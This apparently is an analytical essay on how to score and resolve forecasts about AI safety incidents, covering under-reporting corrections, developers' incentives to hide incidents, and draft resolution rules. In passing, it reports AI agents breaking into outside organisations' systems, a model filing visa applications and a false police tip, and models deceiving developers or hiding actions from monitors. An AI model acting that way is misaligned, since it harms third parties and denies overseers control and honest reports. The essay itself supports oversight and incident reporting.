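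Subtracting one equation from the other gives R − N = (A − B)/(s − u). It follows that

N = B − u·(A − B)/(s − u)

R = N + (A − B)/(s − u).

For the 20% forecast, (A − B)/(s − u) is 0.60/0.48 = 1.25, so N = 0.015 and R = 1.265. If an escape happens, the developer reports it half the time, so the expected score is 0.5 × 1.265 + 0.5 × 0.015 = 0.64, which is A. If no escape happens, a report is still filed 2% of the time, so the expected score is 0.02 × 1.265 + 0.98 × 0.015 = 0.04, which is B. With a 20% chance of an escape, the forecast's expected score is 0.16, the same as if the resolver always knew whether an escape had happened.

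The table gives expected scores under the same assumptions. Lower is better.

| Forecast | Resolver sees the event | Resolver sees only reports, no correction | Resolver sees only reports, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (the true probability) | 0.160 | 0.110 | 0.160 |
| 11.6% | 0.167 | 0.103 | 0.167 |
| 5% | 0.183 | 0.107 | 0.183 |

The correction is easiest to understand when there are no false reports (u = 0). The absence of a report then scores as an ordinary "no", and a report moves the score by 1/s times the usual amount to account for events that nobody reported. The equivalent in machine learning is *missing labels*, which *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) treats as a special case of wrong labels.

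#### What the correction costs

Individual corrected scores can fall outside the Brier score's usual range of 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). A 5% forecast scores −0.035 if there is no report and 1.84 if there is one. Only averages over many questions are meaningful.

Those averages also take longer to stabilize. Liu and Chen show that the correction adds variance, and adds more as s and u get closer together. In the example, the variance of a corrected score is about 2.8 times what it would be if the resolver saw every event. That would raise Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's estimate of the resolved predictions needed to detect a modest edge from about 350 to roughly 970. If developers reported only 20% of escapes, the multiple would be about ten, and the scorer would need more than 3,500 predictions.

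When s equals u, a report is equally likely whether or not the event happened, so no correction can help. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) treats corrected scores as unreliable when the gap between s and u is below 0.05. It used the correction because two standard temperature datasets disagreed about whether extreme heat had occurred. Without the correction, which forecaster appeared best at the highest temperatures depended on the dataset, but with it the AI models beat the conventional forecasting system on both.

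The weather researchers could estimate the error rates because they had both datasets for about 350,000 patches of land, but nobody has a second, independent record of what happens inside AI companies.

### When nobody knows the reporting rate

The Replication Markets project had the same difficulty when it asked forecasters whether scientific findings would replicate. Its organisers wanted to use surrogate scores, and *Replication Markets* (2020) describes the remaining challenge as finding a stand-in for the truth with known error rates.

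Correcting with the wrong reporting rate can distort forecasts as much as not correcting at all. Suppose the resolver assumes that developers report 50% of escapes when they really report 20%. The other assumptions stay the same, and the true chance of an escape is still 20%. Forecasters then get the best expected corrected score by stating 7.5%. If the resolver instead assumes 20% when the true reporting rate is 50%, they get the best expected corrected score by stating 53%.

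Even a correct average reporting rate distorts scores when developers report at different rates. Suppose two developers each have a 20% chance of an escape, but one reports 80% of its escapes and the other 20%. If the resolver corrects both with the average of 50%, the forecast that scores best is 32.5% for the open developer and 7.5% for the secretive one. A forecaster who wrongly believed the open developer was four times as dangerous would outscore one who knew they were equally safe.

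#### Estimating the rate

Reports alone can't show how often events occur. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard model in which events occur at random at some average rate and each has a fixed probability of being reported. The number of reports then depends only on the product of that rate and that probability. Three reports a year are as likely if an average of three escapes occur and all are reported as if an average of 30 occur and each has a 10% chance of being reported. Estimating the true rate requires outside information, such as a few cases in which the reporting rate is known or an expert's estimate of the total.

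Duplicate reports are one source of such information. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) studies systems in which residents report local problems. The first report of an incident establishes that it exists, and later reports of it show how often people report incidents of that kind.

For AI, the equivalent is to take incidents that outsiders found and check whether the developer also filed a report. We can try this crudely for OpenAI in the EU with the 2026 record. Outsiders found three attacks by its agents, on Hugging Face, RubyGems and the German website, and OpenAI is known to have filed a report only on the first. With just three cases, the 95% confidence interval for the filing rate runs from about 1% to 91%, which is far too wide to use. It is also unclear which of the three OpenAI had to report. Outsiders find attacks on other organisations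 much more easily than a model quietly deceiving its developer, so the estimate wouldn't apply to the events that are hardest to see.

Liu and Chen's method needs no verified outcomes. It estimates the sources' error rates from how often three of them agree across many questions, given only whether most of the correct answers are "yes" or "no". The method requires the sources to make their mistakes independently, but developers, victims and journalists don't, because journalists learn of incidents from victims, and a company may file a report because a newspaper has already called.

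Liu and Guo (2019) point out in *Peer Loss Functions* that most corrections need known error rates, and that estimating them introduces further errors. Their method can find the best classifier without knowing the rates, by comparing each prediction with its own label and with labels from unrelated cases. But it still assumes the same error rates for every case, so it would also favour forecasters who think secretive developers are safer.

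### How little silence proves

The reporting rate also determines what anyone can conclude from a year without reports. Suppose three qualifying events are expected across the industry in a year, developers report 20% of them, and there are no false reports. In the model that Brennan and colleagues use, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Zero reports would then be the most likely result, with a probability of exp(−0.6), or about 55%, even though three qualifying events were expected.

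| Events expected per year | 90% reported | 50% reported | 20% reported | 5% reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 61% | 82% | 95% |
| 3 | 7% | 22% | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 14% | 61% |

The table gives the chance of zero reports in a year. If nobody knows the reporting rate, an annual report from California that lists no incidents is compatible with almost any number of actual incidents from zero to ten.

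Someone might think it equally likely that the industry has 3 events a year or 0.3. After a year without a report, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 6% if developers report every event, but only to 37% if they report 20% of events. At 20% reporting, ruling out 3 events a year with 95% confidence would take five years without a report.

Even these figures may give too much weight to an absence of reports, because they assume that developers decide separately whether to report each event. A company's lawyers may settle on one reading of "critical safety incident" and apply it every time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the industry adopts a reading that leads it to report everything, and an 80% chance that it adopts one that leads it to report nothing. The average reporting rate is still 20%, but the chance of zero reports rises from 55% to 81%.

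For a question about a single developer, the absence of a report is only slightly more informative. In the original example, with a 20% chance of an escape, a 50% reporting rate and a 2% false-report rate, the probability that an escape happened is 86% if there is a report and still 11% if there isn't. Raghu and colleagues propose scoring an unfinished run partly as a success and partly as a failure, in proportion to the chance that it would have succeeded. A resolver could likewise treat a year without a report as 11% of a "yes". But to calculate the 11%, the resolver needs the probability of an escape, which is what the forecasters are supposed to provide.

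### When the forecaster files the report

So far we have assumed that the reporting rate is fixed. But a developer that forecasts its own incidents also decides what share of them to report, and it knows its forecast when it decides.

Suppose a developer publicly puts the chance of a critical safety incident at 5% and then has one. If it does not report the incident and nobody finds out, the question resolves "no" and its Brier score is 0.0025. If it files a report that settles the question, its score is 0.9025. Filing therefore worsens its score by 0.9 points.

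A developer that stays silent also risks a fine. If the fine is $1 million, the most California allows for a violation, and the developer has a 10% chance of being caught and fined, the expected fine is $100,000. If the answer stays "no", silence improves the developer's Brier score on this question by 0.9 points, so it is profitable once a point is worth more than $100,000/0.9, or about $111,000, to the company. If the resolver changes the answer to "yes" when the company is caught, the threshold rises to about $123,000. The calculation leaves out lawyers' fees, bad publicity and the conscience of the people involved.

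For a forecast f, the gain from hiding an event is 1 − 2f, the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" answers. The table varies one assumption at a time and keeps the answer at "no" even if the company is caught.

| Assumed situation | Expected fine | Points gained by silence | Silence pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% forecast, $1 million fine, 10% chance of being caught | $100,000 | 0.9 | $111,000 a point |
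| The same, but a 20% forecast | $100,000 | 0.6 | $167,000 |
| The same, but a 50% chance of being caught | $500,000 | 0.9 | $556,000 |
| The same, but a $3 million fine (New York's cap for later violations) | $300,000 | 0.9 | $333,000 |
| The same, but with corrected scores (s = 0.5, u = 0.02) | $100,000 | 1.875 | $53,000 |
| A smaller developer that faces no penalty | $0 | 0.9 | $0 |

Developers that forecast the lowest risk have the most to gain from hiding an incident. The gain falls to zero at a forecast of 50%. Above 50%, hiding an incident worsens the developer's score, so a developer that forecast 90% would have a reason to file a doubtful report.

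The row on corrected scores shows that a statistical correction can make the problem worse. The correction makes each report count for more, to compensate for the missing ones, so it more than doubles the reward for withholding one. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* states that the corrected score is proper only if, given what really happened, the errors in the record don't depend on the forecast. That condition fails here. It also failed for temperatures, so the researchers let the error rates vary with the forecast, which kept the average score right but lost the guarantee that honest forecasts do best. When Liu and Chen have no verified outcomes, they avoid the problem by scoring each person only against other people's reports.

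A developer could go further and choose its forecasts knowing that it won't report incidents. If it never files and always forecasts 0%, every question resolves "no" and it gets a perfect score of zero. A developer that has a true risk of 20%, forecasts it honestly and reports every incident has an expected score of 0.16. A public ranking based on companies' own filings would therefore put the secretive developer ahead of the honest one.

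#### How much a point is worth

Whether a forecaster hides an incident depends on how much a Brier point is worth to it. If the score only appears on a website that few people read, $111,000 is a lot to pay for a point. Averaging the score over many questions also weakens the incentive. Over 100 questions, hiding one incident improves the average by only 0.009, so it is worthwhile only if a full point on the average is worth more than about $11 million.

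That is less reassuring if the scores affect regulation, insurance premiums or large contracts. In Abaluck's proposal, high forecasts could trigger measures as strong as a pause in development, which could cost a leading developer far more than $11 million. Abaluck would partly avoid the problem by having an outside agency run the forecasting systems, but a developer that controlled the filings could still influence which systems appeared accurate.

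The calculation also covers only illegal failures to report. The deception category depends on a judgement about catastrophic risk, so a developer can often conclude in good faith that it owes no report. It then risks no fine, and when it is unsure whether to report, caring even slightly about its forecast score could sway its decision.

### What limits the incentive

Larger fines are the most direct way to deter companies from withholding reports. At the AI Act's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover, a company with a turnover of €10 billion would face a fine of €300 million. If it had a 10% chance of paying that fine, a company that had forecast an incident at 5% would gain by not reporting it only if a point were worth more than about €33 million. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the Commission would first have to establish that the company owed a report.

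The chance of being caught matters as much as the fine, and it depends on who else knows.

**Employees.** An escape that engineers have investigated is hard to keep secret. Suppose 20 employees know about an unreported incident and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 18%. If better legal protection raised each person's chance to 5%, the overall chance would be about 64%. These numbers are also assumed, but they show why it matters whom the law protects. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who sees the logs may not be among the employees the law protects.

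**Victims.** When a model attacks another organisation, the victim can report it even if the developer doesn't, but this is a strong check only when the victim notices the attack and can trace it. OpenAI could hardly have hidden the attack on Hugging Face, but it might have hidden that its agents were responsible, because Hugging Face didn't know whose they were. The Australian government didn't learn of the Medicare breach until months after OpenAI's agent had left.

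A member of the public, such as a researcher who finds suspicious traffic, can report it to the state agencies without the company's cooperation, though the agencies may never review the report. The public also can't see inside a test environment.

Illinois's audits may not catch a missing report. An evaluator who works inside the company and can read its logs would be a better check, particularly for deception that harms no outsider. But a company can limit what the evaluator examines and publishes. OpenAI, for example, chose the dates that METR and Redwood Research could examine after the Hugging Face attack. Arnold and Llerena think third-party auditors could help gather facts after an incident. They also want governments to have their own investigative powers, because authorities often won't know what to ask for until something serious has happened.

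All these checks work better for attacks on outsiders than for a model that deceives its developer and harms nobody. The public doesn't see that kind of deception, and the law gives the developer the most room to decide that no report is due, so a developer's own filings are least suited to settling forecasts about concealment. A resolver might reasonably assume a 50% chance of discovery for a noisy attack and a few per cent for a model that hid its actions from a monitor.

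The organiser of a forecasting tournament could also penalise developers for hiding incidents. If hidden incidents have a 10% chance of discovery, and the resolver corrects the answer afterwards, the penalty would have to exceed 8.1 points to offset the 0.9 that a developer gains when an incident stays hidden. Brier scores run from 0 to 1, so one discovery would cancel the benefit of many good forecasts. That may be fair for deliberate concealment, but it would be very harsh on a company that made an honest legal judgement not to report. Excluding developers proven to have concealed incidents would probably be simpler.

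### Whether scoring would discourage voluntary reports

Scoring could instead reduce the information the public already gets. A developer risks no fine by withholding a voluntary disclosure, so the break-even value is zero. Any disadvantage from disclosing, including a worse Brier score, makes silence more attractive.

Companies already have reasons not to disclose incidents voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information come under more scrutiny than less cooperative ones, and Wei and Heim found that fear of fines discourages reporting in other industries. OpenAI's report to the EU on the Hugging Face break-in is a good test case because lawyers disagree about whether the company had to file it. If OpenAI had forecast a 5% chance of an event that its own filing would confirm, it would have had one more reason to side with the lawyers who thought it didn't have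 to file.

The subtler danger is that developers would look less hard for incidents. Arnold and Llerena describe this problem for risk assessments. A company that must report only what its assessments find gains by doing fewer or worse ones if the law sets no minimum standard for them. Similarly, California's duty to report a critical safety incident starts when the developer discovers it, so a developer that monitors its models' logs less will have fewer reports to file and better scores, without hiding anything it knows. Whistleblowers can't reveal incidents that nobody inside the company noticed. Minimum standards for monitoring would help, and would be worth having even if nobody scored forecasts.

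The stakes again determine how serious the worry is. When a model breaks into another company, the news does the developer far more damage than a score of 0.9025 in a forecasting table, so a developer willing to disclose the break-in is unlikely to be put off by the score. The score is more likely to discourage disclosure of minor incidents, which attract little attention and where the decision to disclose is close. Those are also the incidents that happen often enough to be useful for scoring.

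The anonymous, combined reports that Arnold and Llerena favour would protect companies that look for problems, but they couldn't be used to settle a developer's own forecasts. A tournament organiser could instead use voluntary disclosures to settle only outsiders' forecasts. The developer's disclosure choices would then not affect its own score, but any incidents it left out would still make outsiders' scores less accurate.

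Questions that somebody else can settle are safer for scoring a developer's own forecasts. One example is whether an outside organisation will confirm that the developer's model broke into its systems. The developer can't improve its score on that question by not reporting the break-in, unless the victim doesn't know whose model was responsible.

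## Writing the resolution rules, with a worked example

Resolution rules must cover in advance missing reports, late reports and forecasters who control the evidence. Of the three drafts below, all concerning 2027, one relies on a state agency, one on an independent panel, and one on the developer itself. In all three, forecasts close on 31 December 2026. The resolver gives a provisional answer on 15 February 2028 and a final one on 30 June 2028, after a six-month grace period.

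### Question A: the agency's report

> Will Cal OES state, in its report due on 1 January 2028, that it has reviewed at least one critical safety incident?

- *Source:* the report itself. If the State of California's register of agency reports has no link to it, the resolver asks the Legislature for a copy.
- *Resolver:* one person, named in advance, who works for neither Cal OES nor an AI developer.
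- *Yes:* Cal OES gives a total of one or more, or describes at least one incident that it treats as a critical safety incident.
- *No:* Cal OES gives a total of zero, or reports that nothing it reviewed met the definition.
- *Late report:* the resolver uses it if it is public by 30 June 2028. Otherwise the question is void.
- *Range:* "one to four" means "yes". If the range includes zero, as "fewer than five" does, the resolver asks Cal OES whether the total was zero. If the office won't answer, the question is void.
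- *No figure and no description:* void.
- *Missing first report:* void if Cal OES hasn't filed the report due on 1 January 2027 by 30 June 2027. Each report covers incidents reviewed since the last one, so the second would then include 2026 as well.

The question resolves "yes" only if a developer files, Cal OES accepts that the incident qualifies, and its staff include the incident in the report. The question misses every event below the legal threshold, including another attack like the one on Hugging Face. It may also miss events above the threshold. If three qualifying events happen in a year and each has a 20% chance of being reported by a developer, the chance of a "yes" is at most about 49%.

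One incident is enough for a "yes", so a single developer that reports out of caution can settle the question for the whole industry. In principle, a false report from a member of the public could too, though Cal OES doesn't have to review public reports. Cal OES has the most influence, since it decides when to finish a review and how much to publish.

The void clauses reward forecasters for understating the probability, because the question is more likely to be void when the true answer is "yes". An office that has reviewed no incidents can easily publish a zero, but one that has reviewed one or two has reasons to be vague. Asking Cal OES about an ambiguous range reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

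### Question B: a panel and public evidence

> Will an AI agent gain unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems in 2027?

- *Source:* any evidence made public by 30 June 2028.
- *Resolver:* a panel of three people and a reserve, named in advance, none of whom works for, invests in or takes money from an AI developer. They decide by majority and publish their reasons.
- *Yes:* the panel finds it more likely than not that an agent got past a password, permission or other barrier without the organisation's consent, and that nobody had told the agent to break in there.
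- *No:* the panel has found no such case by the final date.
- *Dates:* the agent must first get in during 2027. If the date is uncertain, the panel chooses the most likely year.
- *Disputes:* if the victim and the developer disagree, the panel relies on independent technical evidence. A developer's denial can't settle the question alone.
- *Agency reports:* if a state agency publishes late, gives only a range or publishes nothing, the panel decides on the other evidence.

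Without the condition that nobody ordered the break-in, any criminal who used an agent as a hacking tool would produce a "yes".

The word "access" also needs care. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy but found the real form when the copy failed to load. The White House's AI task force called Anthropic's incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, while the State Department said nobody had hacked its systems. The applications wouldn't count under the draft because the form was open to everyone, but a question about unauthorised *use*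 would probably resolve "yes" on the same facts.

OpenAI has proposed similar wording for California's law, which would cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). "Could" may suit a regulator who wants early warning, but in a forecast question it would leave the panel arguing about whether failed attempts count.

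As drafted, the question is too easy. Several agents broke into outside organisations in 2026, so informed forecasters would probably give 97% or 99%. If the answer is "yes", those forecasts score 0.0009 and 0.0001, a difference too small to be a useful measure of skill. The panel should settle the same question separately for each developer, for example for agents running on OpenAI's models. It could also settle versions with higher thresholds, such as 5, 20 or 50 organisations.

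Question B covers only break-ins that become public and that somebody traces to an AI agent. It misses deception inside a developer's own systems and attacks that the victim never notices. Developers can distort the result by keeping quiet about attacks that only they can trace. Security firms have an incentive to distort it in the other direction, because blaming an AI agent for an ordinary break-in attracts publicity.

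### Question C: the developer's signed statement

> Will OpenAI file at least one critical safety incident report under a state AI law in 2027?

OpenAI stands here for any developer that agrees, before it forecasts, to sign the statement below.

- *Reports that count:* those the developer files in 2027 because California, New York or Illinois requires them. Voluntary reports about models below the threshold don't count.
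- *Source:* a statement by a senior officer, signed by 31 January 2028, that gives the number of reports filed under each law, including zeros. An agency's confirmation also settles the question.
- *Resolver:* one person, named in advance, who works for neither the developer nor the agencies.
- *Conflict:* the agency's record outweighs the developer's statement.
- *Later changes:* an amended report counts as the same report. One that the agency finds didn't qualify still counts, because the question concerns filing.
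- *Agency's annual report:* a late report, a range or no report at all makes no difference. Even a total of zero doesn't overturn a signed "yes", since the agency may not have reviewed the filing yet.
- *No statement:* if no agency confirms the answer by 30 June 2028, outsiders' forecasts are void and the developer's own forecast gets the worse of its two possible scores.

The penalty for not signing stops a developer from avoiding a bad score by staying silent. Suppose a developer forecast 5% and then filed a report. If silence voided the question, the developer could avoid a score of 0.9025 by not signing. Under the draft, it gets 0.9025 whether or not it signs, while a developer that forecast 5% and filed nothing can sign and get 0.0025. A developer could still sign a false statement, but it would risk being caught.

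Outsiders' scores remain somewhat biased. If the chance of a filing is 20%, and a developer that has filed refuses to sign half the time, only 11% of the questions that settle will resolve "yes", so outsiders would score best by forecasting 11% rather than the true 20%.

This question measures a company's legal judgement as much as its models' behaviour. It misses any incident the company considers unreportable, and the company can influence the answer by choosing how to read the law. Counting reports to the EU's AI Office as well would make it a different question, since OpenAI filed one there about the Hugging Face attack, which California considered below its threshold.

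### One break-in under all three questions

Suppose that on 10 November 2027 an OpenAI agent breaks into a freight company's booking system. OpenAI finds out in December, concludes that catastrophic risk hasn't materially increased, and files nothing. On 20 January 2028, 19 days late, Cal OES publishes its report, which gives a total of zero. OpenAI signs a statement that it filed no reports. On 15 February the resolvers record a provisional "no" for question A, question C and the OpenAI version of question B.

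In March the freight company traces the attack and publishes its findings. The panel changes its answer to "yes", and the other two answers stay at "no". The resolver can now ask Cal OES whether this event was reportable, since Pho reported that the office answered that question about Hugging Face. If the office says it was, the resolver has found one qualifying event without a report. With enough such cases, a scorer could estimate the reporting rate for the correction formula, at least for attacks that outsiders can see.

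### Fallback sources

If the official source fails, questions A and C should be void, because settling them from a press database would change the question. Question B needs other sources from the start. GovAI lists those the public learned of recent incidents from: AI firms, the companies that agents breached, independent researchers and government evaluators.

| Source | What it counts | How it goes wrong |
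|---|---|---|
| Developers' own disclosures | Incidents that a company chooses to describe | The company picks the timing and the details |
| AI Incident Database | Distinct events that caused or nearly caused harm, mostly from press reports | The total depends on press interest and a few contributors |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards found in news coverage | A well-publicised year looks like a dangerous one, and AI-generated summaries may contain errors |
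| Outside evaluators' reports | Events within the scope that a company allows | The evaluators may see nothing outside that scope |
| Court filings | Events that lead to a lawsuit or prosecution | Complaints contain allegations, and judgments can take years |

Developers' disclosures are the most detailed, but Fischer and Presta note that companies decide how, when and what to report. One of the visa applications dates from May 2026, and Anthropic told the State Department in October. According to Curi and colleagues, the company's public report confirmed that a model had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip but gave no details about the other government agencies involved. The campaign group ARI and its co-signatories complained in a September letter to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully transparent about loss of control over unreleased models (ARI, 2026). Companies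 may also have a motive to exaggerate. The Next Web reports a journalist's suggestion that OpenAI benefits from showing how good its unreleased models are at hacking.

Government policy could change the number of disclosures too. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software vendor, says that in November the task force advised federal agencies to limit liability for the next 12 months for companies that report voluntarily. If agencies follow that advice, disclosures could rise in 2027 even if incidents don't.

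#### Scoring on a public database

One hackathon team has already made forecasts that the AI Incident Database can settle. The team trained a statistical model on entries from the 1990s to 2025 and forecast that recorded incidents per year would be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030. If the baseline is the 233 incidents recorded in 2024, that would be about 1,400 to 2,600 a year.

The team tested its method by hiding the data for 2022 to 2024, forecasting those years and comparing the results with a baseline that extended the recent average. The model didn't beat the baseline every year, but did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. The team then used the errors from this test to adjust the width of its forecast ranges, so the reliability of those ranges needs to be checked against later totals rather than the same years.

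If the forecast is a 90% range, a scorer can use the standard interval score, which is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses it. Lower scores are better. If there are 2,000 incidents in 2030, the score is 1,200, the width of the range. If there are 1,200 incidents, 200 below the range, the score is 1,200 + 20 × 200 = 5,200.

The resolution rules for such a forecast must set a date for taking the total, because people add incidents to the database late. The team had to scale up its figures for the latest, incomplete year. The rules must also specify that the total counts incidents rather than press reports, because the database combines many press reports of one event into a single incident.

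Even with those rules, the outcome is the number of incidents people recorded. The team noted that one person had compiled half the reports. If that person stopped, the count could fall sharply even if AI systems caused harm just as often. The database also covers everything from scams to software failures, so a good score for forecasting its total is weak evidence of skill at forecasting escapes.

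#### Auditors and courts

Outside evaluators may soon provide more evidence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. But the companies' accord with the government is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a panel can't assume the auditors will be free to publish.

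The panel should treat a complaint in a lawsuit as a lead to investigate, and an admission or a court's finding as strong evidence. Few findings will arrive in time, because a court is unlikely to decide a case about an attack in late 2027 by June 2028.

### When the law changes

Questions A and C depend on legal reporting duties, so a change in the law can alter their answers even if AI systems stay the same. They need three more clauses to handle this. Question B doesn't need these clauses because it doesn't depend on any reporting duty.

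- *Amended definition:* if California changes the definition of a critical safety incident, or which developers must report, and the change takes effect after forecasts close and before the end of 2027, question A is void. Question C stops counting reports to any state that makes such a change, from the date it takes effect.
- *Federal rule in place of state reports:* if Cal OES accepts a federal rule during 2027, question A is void. Question C counts reports under the federal rule if the incident also meets the state's own definition, and the developer's signed statement must include them.
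- *Federal pre-emption:* if a federal law or court order stops California from enforcing its reporting duty for more than 30 days in 2027, question A is void. Question C drops any state in that position, and is void if none remains.

Whether these clauses apply depends only on the law, not on how the question would resolve. If the definition widens, a "no" becomes void too, even though an industry with no incidents under a wide definition would have none under a narrow one. If only the "yes" answers became void, forecasters would again gain by understating the risk.

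#### Where the definition stands

OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor those models for break-ins. It asked in the last days of the legislative session, and in November the governor was still proposing to expand incident reporting, so the definition probably hasn't changed yet. New Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so an ordinary bill signed in 2027 wouldn't affect these questions. The clause also covers changes in who must report, because the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee expects the Department of Technology to advise on this.

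#### Where a federal substitute stands

Cal OES doesn't appear to have accepted any federal rule, and there is no obvious candidate. On 9 October the White House task force announced that disclosing incidents "is not optional", but Curi and colleagues point out that it didn't make the penalties clear. Hoefer reports that the task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for companies to report incidents to federal officials. Federal standards and security agencies published voluntary practices for incident response the next day.

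Under California's statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, Cal OES may accept even a voluntary federal "guidance document" if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's and it is intended to address catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to use the document must declare this to Cal OES, and then breaks California law if it fails to meet the federal standards. The resolver will know when Cal OES accepts a document, because that requires a regulation, but may not know which developers have switched to it. The signed statement in question C should therefore give the date of any declaration.

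#### Where pre-emption stands

No federal statute overrides the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) identifies an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement as the main attempts to override them in the past year. The clause covers court orders because the executive order, signed in December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

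In Congress, support has moved away from overriding the states. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft that would have displaced state laws temporarily. According to the July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new incident-reporting obligations, with the California, New York and Illinois laws as named targets. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay on the bill, warned that this ban did not depend on the federal duties. If a court struck down those duties, the ban would remain, and a resolver could be left with neither state nor federal reports.

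In November Rep. Lori Trahan changed the approach so that the bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Hashim, Irwin and Ford found in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that none of the three main federal bills would override stronger state laws.

California's reporting duty might still count as the weaker one. The July summary's definition of a critical safety incident includes theft of a model's weights and loss of control, and doesn't mention injury. If the final bill keeps that definition, it would require federal reports of many events that the state laws exclude. Reports would go to a new official in the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. The SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the three bills, is unlikely to affect questions about 2027, because most of its measures wouldn't apply until July 2028 even if Congress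 passed it in January.

### A checklist for question writers

1. Decide whether the question concerns an event, a report or an agency's statement, and word it accordingly.
2. Test the wording on known incidents, including one that should not count.
3. Set separate dates for the last forecast, the end of the event period and the final answer.
4. Write down what happens if the source is late, vague or missing.
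5. Name the resolver and a reserve, and exclude anyone with a stake in the answer.
6. For each void clause, check whether a "yes" would make a void more likely.
7. Get the developer's commitment to release information before it forecasts.
8. Add clauses for changes in the law.
9. Save a dated copy of the evidence, because web pages and databases change.

### The fewest fields an agency would need to publish

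Resolvers don't need the full incident reports. Four fields for each report would settle most questions about a single developer.

| Field | Why the resolver needs it | Does the agency have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's name | To match the incident to a forecast | Yes |
| Quarter in which the incident happened | To put it in the right forecast period | Yes, the form asks for the date |
| Legal category | To distinguish deception from, say, a theft that injured someone | Usually, in the developer's reasons |
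| Status: under review, accepted or rejected | To know whether the answer may change | Yes, once it starts its review |

The agency would also have to list the developers that filed nothing. Otherwise a resolver couldn't tell a developer with no reports from one the agency had left out.

The annual reports must be anonymous, so publishing names in them would take a change in the law. Without names, an agency could still publish the number of incidents by quarter and category, the number of different developers involved, and the date it stopped adding incidents. Those figures would settle question A and questions about industry-wide totals. Cal OES could include them in its first report without asking developers for anything new, though it might have to combine categories to keep a company from being identified.
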